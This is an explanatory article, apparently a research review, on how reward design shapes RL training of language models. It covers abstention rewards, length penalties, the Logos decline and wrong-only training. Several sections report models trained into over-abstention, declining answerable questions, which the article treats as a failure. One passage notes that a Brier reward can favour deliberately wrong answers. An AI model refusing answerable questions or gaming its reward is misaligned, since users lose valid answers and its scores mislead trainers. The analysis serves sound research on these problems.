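The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1. A reward of −0.5 for abstaining puts the threshold at 0.25, and a reward of +0.5 puts it at 0.75. As expected from the arithmetic, when the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 and then +0.5, abstentions rose from 15.4 to 24.0 and then 33.7 per cent. Wrong answers fell from 26.9 to 19.4 and then 15.8 per cent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of control over the trade-off across several models and datasets.

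Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This favours a reward of 0 because it is equivalent to the three-level reward. On that measure, the model trained with 0 gets 37.2 and the one trained with +0.5 gets 34.7. If an abstention were worth half a point in the final score, the model trained with +0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2. Choosing the best penalty therefore requires deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

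### Models that stop answering

In one run, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based program. The trained model then abstained on nearly every CRAG question, getting 3.6 per cent wrong and essentially none right. Simple rules can reject a right answer in an unexpected form. These mistakes make the model's chance of earning a point look lower than it is, which probably helped push the apparent chance below the threshold for answering.

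Gao and colleagues found heavy abstention even when a language model graded the answers. They trained the same two models on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and compared two-level and three-level rewards with their own method, KARL.

| Training on NaturalQuestions | Llama: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
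| Two-level reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Three-level reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

After three-level training, Qwen abstained on 83 per cent of the questions and lost about half of its original right answers. A penalty of 1 makes heavy caution worthwhile for a model that gets only 37 per cent right when it always answers. The three-level Qwen scores 6.8 on right minus wrong answers, compared with 2.1 for KARL and −26 for the model that always answers. A smaller penalty would suit people who would rather have more answers and accept more mistakes.

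The researchers attribute the rapid early shift towards abstaining to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, all of which pushed the model towards abstaining. Early in training, these groups greatly outnumbered the other mixed groups that contained abstentions. In the worst run, with a batch size of 64, the model quickly reached 100 per cent abstention. Every attempt then scored 0, so all the centred weights were zero and learning stopped, which the researchers call the "abstention trap".

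KARL rewards an abstention only if every answer in the group is wrong. If any answer is right, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the two-level reward so that the model can improve its answers before learning when to abstain. When the researchers used the two-level reward for all the questions in this stage, the model stopped abstaining and didn't start again in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reward. KARL also treats one lucky guess as a sign that the model can answer the question, which may be why models trained with it make more mistakes than models trained with the three-level reward.

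Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how penalizing wrong answers to hard questions can also make a model stop answering easy ones. A model has a general tendency to answer that affects many questions. If the training set is so hard that answering everything has a negative expected score, training lowers this tendency, and the model answers fewer easy questions as well as fewer hard ones.

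Once a model has learned to say "I don't know" almost every time, it is slow to start answering again. If it answers with probability q, the reward gradient on the decision to answer contains the factor q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is one-half but only about 0.001 when q is 0.001. Training usually also includes a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but the penalty's gradient on this decision contains the same factor, so it weakens as q nears zero, just when it is needed. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

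The team tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mix of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer them, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and resumed only after more than 6,000, though the team ran that test just once.

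This may explain why the three-level reward worked better for Wei and colleagues than for Gao and colleagues. Before training, Llama was right on 53 per cent of the CRAG questions it answered when it had documents, just above the threshold of one-half. On NaturalQuestions in the later study, Llama was right on 41 per cent of the questions it answered and Qwen on 34 per cent. Neither team set out to test this explanation, and Che and colleagues chose their training mix to meet the conditions for a collapse.

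Dividing by the standard deviation can also cause the opposite error. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers. The answer gets a weight of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Training therefore encourages a model that rarely answers to answer whenever p is above 0.5, regardless of the penalty. With k = 9, the designer wants it to abstain whenever p is below 0.9.

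Several teams have tried to prevent over-refusal by adjusting the reward for abstaining during training. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, the reward depends on how often an earlier version of the model got the question right, with a correction when a batch contains too many or too few refusals. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the three-level reward for keeping the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. But a fixed threshold already leads to more abstentions on harder questions, because p is lower. If wrong answers do the same harm on easy and hard questions, there is no reason to change the threshold.

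### Other questions and poor confidence

A model that learns to abstain on one set of questions may abstain too much on another. Gao and colleagues tested the models they had trained on NaturalQuestions on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The three-level Llama abstained on 57 per cent of them and got 39.0 per cent right, down from 55.8 per cent before training. The two-level model got 66 per cent right, so many of those abstentions were unnecessary. KARL scored higher than the three-level model even when wrong answers were subtracted from right ones, at 48.2 to 35.0.

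The same Llama abstained on 28 per cent of a set of difficult reasoning tasks, up from 2 per cent, and its right answers fell from 64.3 to 53.4 per cent. On school mathematics problems, its right answers rose slightly, from 83.7 to 85.5 per cent. Wei and colleagues found a similarly small gain on those problems after training on CRAG. Training a model to abstain can leave its performance on some other tasks unharmed, but a developer would have to test each new one.

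To abstain well, a model also needs some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. *CalibraRL* (2026) examines a model that answers questions from retrieved documents, and finds an average gap of about 32 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Training can correct uniform overconfidence, because the penalties come from the model's actual mistakes. Correction is harder when the internal sign is similar for right and wrong answers. In this study, many wrong answers had confidence above 0.8, and the model said "I don't know" to some questions that it usually got right when it answered.

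Even a well-calibrated model needs different confidence thresholds for different uses, but training with a fixed penalty teaches only one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to follow stated confidence targets, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training with randomly chosen targets was unstable. Its model instead gives an answer and a confidence level every time, so that the user can set the threshold afterwards.

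Che and colleagues recommend the same separation. During training, the model must always answer, and its confidence c is given a Brier score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right.

Used alone, this score can favour a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right and an honest confidence of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 1. The training therefore needs a separate reward for being right. If that reward is 2, the honest attempt's expected total rises to 1.39, while the deliberate error still scores 1.

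This training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. With the threshold applied afterwards, the share of easy questions it would answer rose from 47 to about 80 per cent. The researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, and have not tested whether confidence the model states in words would work as well.

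## A length reward that punished correct solutions

A correct answer that is longer than necessary can receive a middle grade between right and wrong, as "I don't know" can. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 use about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to add 2 and 3, while models that answer directly need about ten. Every token adds time and expense, so developers often reward short correct answers more than long correct ones. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes how a rule of this kind began to make correct answers less likely.

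### Full marks, half marks and none

Vollmer, who built the two Metis-1.6 language models alone, used the length reward while training the larger one, Logos, on mathematics and science problems. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. Wrong answers earned 0. Correct answers earned 1 if no longer than the group's median correct answer and 0.5 if longer. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average from each reward and divided the result by a scale shared across the batch. The division cannot change the result's sign.

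The rule has no negative scores, and every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. But suppose a share p of the answers are correct, half of them short and half long. The average reward is

p × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) = 0.75p,

so a long correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.75p, which is negative when p is above two-thirds. In a group of 16, that means 11 or more correct answers.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Average reward | Advantage of a short correct answer | Advantage of a long correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
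|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 10 | 0.469 | +0.531 | +0.031 | −0.469 |
| 11 | 0.531 | +0.469 | −0.031 | −0.531 |
| 12 | 0.5625 | +0.4375 | −0.0625 | −0.5625 |
| 16 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | none |

These are the advantages before scaling. The same long solution has a positive advantage on a hard problem and a negative one on an easy problem.

If a long correct answer loses λ points instead of 0.5, the threshold is (1 − λ)/(1 − λ/2). With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 95 per cent correct, so in groups of 16, training makes long correct answers less likely only when every answer is correct. With λ = 1, the threshold is zero because a long correct answer scores the same as a wrong one. Some systems deliberately score long answers this way. *DLER* (2025) describes a "truncation penalty" that gives zero to any answer over a length limit.

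The preference for short answers comes from the scores, although Vollmer blames the comparison with the group's average, as do Li and colleagues. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, so the pressure on long answers would remain without it. In the group with 12 correct, each long correct answer would get a weight of +0.5 without centring, and each short one +1. The short answers would still become more likely at the expense of the long ones. On average, the long ones would lose as much probability as they do with centring, which makes the preference visible in the sign of each weight.

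This preference may be harmless on an easy problem, because the short answers are correct too. But the model may also learn to cut its reasoning short on problems that need more of it.

### Steps 40, 50 and 78

Logos had already lost accuracy before the reasoning stage began. An earlier round of reinforcement learning made its answers much shorter, and its scores fell on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics contest. Vollmer attributes that loss to the choice of training problems. Three-quarters of them were formatting and tool-calling tasks that needed only short answers, and none were science problems.

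| Version of Logos | GPQA Diamond (%) | Median tokens | HMMT (%) | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reinforcement learning | 52.02 | 13,857 | 39.39 | 42,377 |
| Start of the reasoning stage | 35.86 | 978 | 12.12 | 7,864 |
| Step 40 | 43.94 | 1,122 | 36.36 | 9,862 |
| Step 50 | 41.41 | 1,002 | 42.42 | 7,964 |
| Step 78 | 34.34 | 676 | 24.24 | – |

In the first 40 steps the model recovered about half of its loss on GPQA Diamond and most of its loss on HMMT. By step 50 it had passed its original HMMT score with answers less than a fifth as long. By step 78 it had lost all of its gain on GPQA Diamond and more than half of its gain on HMMT.

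According to Vollmer, the average share of correct answers had by then passed 56.7 per cent, and the share in groups for easier problems was above two-thirds. Training was therefore making valid solutions of roughly 1,200 to 3,000 tokens less likely. Vollmer's main evidence is that the model at step 40 already gave short answers and scored well, so short reasoning alone could not explain the later decline.

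This explanation is plausible, but the run doesn't prove it. The median GPQA answer shrank by another 40 per cent between steps 40 and 78, and a strong reward for short answers could have caused that even if no correct answer had a negative weight. The average of 56.7 per cent is also below the threshold, so the explanation depends on how many groups were well above average. The HMMT result is noisy too, since the fall after step 50 amounts to six problems out of 33.

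### Setting the negative weights to zero

Vollmer's fix is one line of code that sets a correct answer's advantage to zero if it is negative. In the group with 12 correct answers, this raises the advantage of the long correct answers from −0.0625 to 0, while the short correct answers stay at +0.4375 and the wrong answers stay at −0.5625.

Long correct answers can still become less likely under this fix, because short ones continue to gain probability. If a policy chooses between a short correct answer and a long correct one with equal probability, the original rule gives them weights of +0.25 and −0.25, and the fix changes these to +0.25 and 0. The average shift towards the short answer is then half as large.

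Vollmer never tried the fix on the reasoning version of Logos, the one that had declined. Its training stage had finished before the fix existed, and Vollmer didn't rerun it. Three other specialised versions, for code, knowledge and tool use, trained with the fix for only 2, 18 and 20 steps respectively. The knowledge version's HMMT score rose from 12.12 to 33.33 per cent, but this doesn't show that the fix helped, because the reasoning version had made a similar gain in its first 40 steps without it. All of this evidence comes from one researcher working on one model, and no run changed only the treatment of long correct answers.

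### When the whole group gets the same penalty

A penalty can also have no effect. In *PowerAtlas*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train language models to write a day's schedule for power plants and data-centre tasks. A schedule in the wrong format gets a fixed penalty, and any other schedule gets a quality score. If every schedule in a group has the wrong format, they all get the same penalty and the model learns nothing from it, as with the eight failed attempts in the earlier example.

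One usable attempt is enough to restore the training signal. If one schedule out of eight has the right format, it gets a weight of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A penalty therefore works only if another attempt in the same group does better. A model that never produces a better attempt has to learn to do so another way, and Jiang and colleagues first train theirs to imitate solved examples.

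The results with Falcon3-3B, a small open model, fit this account. Before training, it produced a usable power schedule in only 3 of 40 cases, and its average violation of the grid and task limits was 11,079 megawatt-hours. A version trained without the imitation stage still averaged 10,730. The average was 682 with imitation alone and 217 with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. But the versions did not all have the same training budget, and the comparison doesn't show that groups of identical failures caused the difference.

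Penalizing failed answers according to their length provides a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) examines this with a group of two wrong answers, one slightly shorter than the other. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shorter gets +1 and the longer −1, whether they differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. A trivial difference between two wrong answers therefore counts as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. According to the paper's proof, the weights grow without limit as the lengths converge, but in a group of two the standard deviation shrinks at the same rate as the difference in penalties, so the weights stay at +1 and −1.

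*APR* (2026) finds a similar problem in groups where every answer is correct. If each answer earns a reward of 1 minus β times its excess length, GRPO's scaling cancels β, so a tiny length penalty has as much effect as a large one. The paper avoids this by excluding these groups from training, as the algorithm DAPO does. In Vollmer's setting, this would remove the groups that penalize long correct answers most, but groups with 11 to 15 correct answers out of 16 would remain.

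### Earlier reports of the sign change

Li and colleagues had found the same sign change a year earlier. Their example has six answers, three of them correct. Without a length penalty, the correct answers score 1 each. With the penalty, they score 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the advantage of the longest correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17. The sign changes here even though only half the answers are correct, so the two-thirds threshold is specific to Vollmer's scores, and a harsher length penalty lowers it.

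Li and colleagues also calculated the weights that six published length rewards would give to a group of ten answers, eight of them correct. All six gave at least one correct answer a negative weight. HAPO, which compares each answer with the shortest correct answer so far, gave negative weights to six of the eight correct answers.

Another of the six, LASER-D, gives a correct answer 1 point, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer is short enough, and subtracts nothing for length. In the example, seven correct answers earn 1.5, the longest earns 1 and the two wrong ones earn 0. The average is 1.15, so the longest correct answer has a negative advantage even though it earned the full point for being correct. Withholding the bonus therefore lowers the probability of that answer, just as a penalty would.

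*DRPO* addresses this by comparing correct answers only with each other. Each correct answer gets a positive weight, larger for shorter answers, and a separate part of the objective makes wrong answers less likely. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut the average length by 51 per cent and accuracy by 2.6 per cent. An earlier method that penalises long correct answers cut length by 38 per cent and accuracy by 7.1 per cent. The two methods use different underlying algorithms, so the sign of the weights may explain only part of the gap.

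*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to the test that is missing for Metis. It compares training accuracy under plain GRPO, under GRPO with a length penalty, and under the same penalty plus a rule that keeps the weights of correct answers positive and those of wrong answers at or below zero. It links the reversed signs to lower accuracy and notes that a wrong answer can also get a positive weight. For example, if wrong answers score 0 and answers over the length limit score −1, a group with four of each averages −0.5, so the wrong answers are above average and training encourages them.

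### Whether easy problems should have a stronger length penalty

*GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) deliberately penalises long correct answers on easy problems. On hard problems, it applies either no length penalty or only the one used in DAPO, to protect the model's ability to find correct answers. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) also uses a strong length penalty for easy problems and a minimal one for hard problems.

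*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) recommends multiplying the reward for correctness by a length score instead of adding the two. A multiplied length score has little influence when rewards are low and more as the model improves, while an added one has the same influence throughout. Vollmer's rule also multiplies, since it halves the reward for a long correct answer and leaves a wrong one at zero. The paper counts the extra pressure to be brief at high success rates as an advantage, but Vollmer blames it for the decline of Logos. Which view is right depends on whether a model can learn to be brief on easy problems without becoming too brief on hard ones.

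*ERR+* (2026) instead compares each answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same problem, because a fixed penalty per token would fall most heavily on hard problems, which need longer answers. It also limits the length adjustment so that one extremely long answer cannot obscure the differences between the others. When every answer in a group is correct, the longer ones still score below the average.

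There is more agreement about wrong answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward for correct answers only with one for all answers. Limiting the reward to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter answers. When it applied to all answers, a short wrong answer could receive about as much reward as a long correct one, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers.

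Length can affect training even when the reward ignores it. GRPO divides each answer's update by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter as much downward push per token as one of 1,000. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model trained with this averaging wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right, and the weaker push may be one reason. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token in a wrong answer gets the same push however long the answer is.

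## A language model trained only on its wrong answers

When a language model attempts a problem several times, some answers are usually right and others wrong, and most training methods use both. A developer can also train on only the right answers or only the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues tried each and found that training only on wrong answers improved a model's accuracy almost as much as standard training, while preserving more variety in its answers. The choice between rewarding successes and penalising failures long predates language models, and its effects are easiest to see in simpler learners.

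### Ignoring failures or penalising them

A learning automaton chooses among a fixed set of actions and adjusts their probabilities after each success or failure. If action i succeeds, its probability rises and all the others shrink:

pᵢ ← pᵢ + a(1 − pᵢ), and pⱼ ← (1 − a)pⱼ for every other action j.

If action i fails, it loses probability and the others share the loss equally:

pᵢ ← (1 − b)pᵢ, and pⱼ ← (1 − b)pⱼ + b/(r − 1).

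Here r is the number of actions, and a and b are small learning rates. *Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) gives the standard names. The rule is called reward–inaction when b = 0, because nothing changes after a failure. It is called reward–penalty when b = a, and reward–ε-penalty when b is much smaller than a.

If one button works 80 per cent of the time and another works 40 per cent of the time, reward–inaction ends up pressing just one of them. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) reports that the rule converges with probability 1 to a single action, but this can be the wrong one. Once an action's probability has reached 1, it can never come down. If both buttons start at 0.5 and a = 0.1, two early successes with the worse button raise its probability to 0.595, so the automaton presses it more often and has more chances to reinforce it. Lowering a makes this mistake less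 likely. *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (2015) describes reward–inaction as ε-optimal, meaning that a small enough a brings the expected success rate as close as the designer likes to that of the best action.

Reward–penalty has no such trap, because even the better button sometimes fails and each failure moves probability to the other one. If p is the probability of pressing the better button, its expected change is

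a × [0.6(1 − p) − 0.2p],

which is zero at p = 0.75. In the long run the automaton presses the better button three times in four and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, when always pressing it would give 80 per cent. With b a tenth of a, the balance moves to about p = 0.95.

Ignoring failures therefore lets the automaton settle on one action, occasionally the wrong one, while penalising them prevents it from settling even on the right one. This failure to settle is a milder problem for a language model solving mathematics problems, because a reliable marking program never marks a right answer wrong, so the penalties stop once the model stops making mistakes.

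### Correct-only and wrong-only training

Zhu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. Each training batch had 1,024 problems with eight attempts at each. Correct-only training used only the right answers, each with a weight of +1, and wrong-only training used only the wrong answers, each with a weight of −1. For comparison, they also trained the models with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the baseline.

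They had to turn off the usual subtraction of the average, which would have reduced every weight in wrong-only training to zero.

The main measure was Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right, averaged over the problems. If the model writes n answers and c are right, the estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With eight answers, two of them right, there are 70 ways to choose four and 15 of those contain no right answer, so Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Pass@1 is simply 2/8 = 0.25. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, whereas Pass@256 shows whether the model can find a right answer at all when it has many tries. With that many tries, though, a right answer may also come from faulty reasoning or a lucky guess.

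These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics contest:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
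| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, wrong-only training raised single-try accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, although the model never received an update towards a right answer. Its Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, stayed at 96.9 per cent. Correct-only training raised single-try accuracy by 10.9 points but lowered Pass@256 to 91.2 per cent. With four or more tries, the correct-only model did worse than the original model.

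The AIME results are less certain. The contest has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 at k = 256 is two problems. Correct-only training also had the best single-try score on AIME.

The last row is a compromise that Zhu and colleagues call Weighted-REINFORCE. It trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by λ = 0.1, so a right answer has a weight of +0.1 and a wrong one −1. It matched PPO's best single-try score on MATH and lost only 0.2 points at k = 256.

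Qwen3-4B showed a larger contrast. The model has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering, but the researchers trained and tested it with that mode off. With the mode on, the original model gets 94.5 per cent on MATH in a single try. Wrong-only training raised the non-thinking mode to 94.0 per cent and GRPO raised it to 93.9, while correct-only training did not improve it. Penalising mistakes was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

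### A penalty on one of three tokens

To choose each token, a language model gives every possible token a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose only three tokens are possible. A has probability 0.6 and is wrong, B has 0.3 and is right, and C has 0.1 and is also wrong.

In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, penalising a sampled token y changes its logit in proportion to −π(y)(1 − π(y)) and the logit of every other token v in proportion to +π(y)π(v). Penalising A therefore changes the logits by −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24 for A, +0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18 for B and +0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06 for C. A reward reverses the signs, so rewarding B gives +0.21 for B, −0.18 for A and −0.03 for C. The last two rows show the probabilities after adding these changes to the logits in full.

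| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Logit change from penalising A | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Logit change from rewarding B | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Probability after penalising A | 0.504 | 0.383 | 0.113 |
| Probability after rewarding B | 0.518 | 0.382 | 0.100 |

B's probability rises to about 0.38 either way, but C's rises noticeably only when the model is penalised for A. The penalty contains no information about which of the other tokens is right, so where the lost probability goes depends on the model's existing preferences, called its prior. B was three times as likely as C, so its logit rises three times as much.

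This differs from the automaton's penalty, which shares the lost probability equally. A language model has many thousands of possible tokens, so equal sharing would give most of the lost probability to nonsense. An entropy bonus, a common way to keep answers varied, rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly and has a similar fault. In this example, it would raise the logit of C by 0.14 and the logit of B by only 0.09, because C is the least likely.

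Zhu and colleagues point out that the factor 1 − π(y) also protects what the model has learned well. If the model gives a token a probability of 99 per cent, perhaps because grammar requires it, a penalty for a wrong answer containing that token barely lowers its probability.

### What happens when the prior is poor

Suppose A has probability 0.6, C has 0.399 and the right token B has 0.001. Penalising A raises the logit of C by 0.2394 and the logit of B by 0.0006. The model replaces one wrong answer with another and must then make the new mistake often enough to unlearn it. Rewarding B would help far more each time, but the model would produce B only about once in 1,000 attempts. If B never appears, neither method can do much, and it is better to start by showing the model worked solutions.

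The published evidence for wrong-only training comes from models with good priors for this task. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning, and they list this as a limitation. Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of wrong-only steps, but it did not decline this way with the weighted version. Even a small reward for right answers seems to stabilize training, perhaps because it moves the probability taken from wrong answers toward right ones.

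### The same average update, but a different path

Rewarding only successes and penalising only failures give the same update on average, as the arithmetic of policy gradients showed. In the three-token example, penalising C changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09. Adding the changes from penalising A gives totals of −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, the same as rewarding B.

The training schemes in the experiment differ only in the baseline subtracted from each answer's score, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A baseline of 0 gives right and wrong answers weights of 1 and 0, which is correct-only training, while a baseline of 1 gives them weights of 0 and −1, which is wrong-only training. The weighted version corresponds to a baseline of about 0.91, apart from an overall scale factor.

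A real training run, however, updates the model on a few samples at a time, and each update changes what the model samples next. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, each with probability 0.5. Correct-only training raises the probability of whichever one the model samples. The expected change in each probability is zero, but the solution that appears first becomes more likely to appear again, and over many steps the model can end up writing almost only that one or almost only the other. Wrong-only training makes no update here because there are no mistakes to penalise.

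This would explain why correct-only training loses so much at k = 256. A model that settles on one way of solving problems has fewer alternatives when that way fails. Zhu and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's outputs, which is higher when probability is spread over more options. Entropy fell quickly in correct-only training and stayed close to its original level in wrong-only training. Their training also differed from the simple averages because it reused each batch for several updates and limited the size of each change.

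Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied how baselines affect learning paths in much simpler problems. In one, an agent chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start, it has a less than 1 per cent chance of choosing the best action and about an 88 per cent chance of choosing the worst. To rule out differences in variance as an explanation, the researchers raised or lowered the minimum-variance baseline by one-half, which gives two baselines with equal variance.

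With the lower baseline, the agent committed quickly, sometimes to the action that pays 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action, but more slowly. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that scores above the baseline, as most actions do when the baseline is low. A high baseline leaves most actions below it, so the agent keeps trying others. Chung and colleagues call these behaviours committal and non-committal.

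An even simpler problem has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline turns the rewards into 2 and 1, so even the action with reward 0 is reinforced. Out of 100 runs, between 5 and 22 settled on that worse action, depending on the step size. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because the worse action then becomes less likely each time it is chosen.

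The researchers proved that an agent can get stuck forever when it trains with the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so a rare action can cause an enormous change. The ordinary policy gradient keeps its updates bounded, and they proved a convergence result in its favour for the two-action problem. Language models normally train with the ordinary gradient, so this work doesn't prove that training only on correct answers gets permanently stuck. But the ordinary gradient showed the same committal and non-committal patterns in their experiments, and these patterns match the loss of variety that Zhu and colleagues found.

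*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures commitment by how fast the probability of all other actions would shrink if the agent sampled the same action forever. The paper suggests that slowing this decline may be a more important benefit of a baseline than reducing variance.

### Right steps inside wrong answers

Most wrong answers contain some correct steps. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, and all eight begin with the same correct step. With group centring, the right answers raise that step exactly as much as the wrong ones lower it. In wrong-only training, the six wrong answers give the step a total weight of −6, with nothing to offset it. Over many samples, openings that fail more often would get larger penalties, so the correct step could still gain probability relative to them. But a small batch may not include those other openings.

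The problem also occurs in ordinary GRPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had small models answer mathematics questions eight times each and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update, measured how much the probability of the right answers had changed, and then reset the model. Some right answers barely gained probability and others lost it. This happened even though their weights were positive, unlike those of the long solutions that a length reward had pushed below average.

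When the researchers set all the negative weights to zero, the right answers often gained several times as much probability. The worst cases had wrong answers that were very nearly right, including some with the right result in the wrong format. These answers share most of their text with the right ones, so lowering the probability of that text makes the right answers less likely too. According to the paper's theory, the damage also grows when the model's internal representations of tokens in right and wrong answers are similar.

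Removing the penalties altogether and training only on right answers still gave average performance 1.3 per cent lower than full GRPO, and for some questions the penalties helped the right answers gain probability. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on the tokens that do the most damage, which they identify using the right answers in the group. This consistently improved on GRPO in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

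*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that call search tools between steps. It identifies another danger in wrong answers to which the model already assigns a low probability. These get disproportionately large updates, which can lower the probability of right answers too.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong answers can contain much useful reasoning. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to imitate 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers, taken from a public set by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The trained model scored 41.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 52.8 per cent after the same training on 19,000 solutions with correct final answers. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model scored 10 per cent. Even the failed solutions included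 checking, backtracking and attempts at a different approach.

They fix this by splitting each wrong answer into steps and having two other models judge each one. If both judge a step correct, training multiplies its penalty by a number β between −1 and 1. With β = 1 the step gets the full penalty, with β = 0 it gets none, and with a negative β the training encourages it. This requires a judge that can spot a correct step in a failed solution, which simple right-or-wrong marking does not.

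### Penalties for mistakes the model no longer makes

Generating answers is slow, so many systems have one set of computers write answers while another updates the model. The model may have changed by the time it is trained on an answer, which causes more trouble when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

The three-token example helps explain this. Each time the model samples C, the rare mistake, a standard update changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The penalty therefore raises the logit of A, the common mistake, twice as much as that of B, the right answer. This does little harm with fresh samples, because the model writes A six times as often as C and is penalised each time. But if a batch contains many old copies of C and few of A, the penalties can make A more likely, even though it is now the model's most frequent mistake.

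Penalties from an old batch also don't fade as the penalized tokens become less likely. The push on a sampled token's logit is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so this factor rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01. A model that samples fresh answers would write a token with probability 0.01 only about once in 100 attempts, so the average push on it would be small. Training on an old batch applies the full push every time the token appears in the batch.

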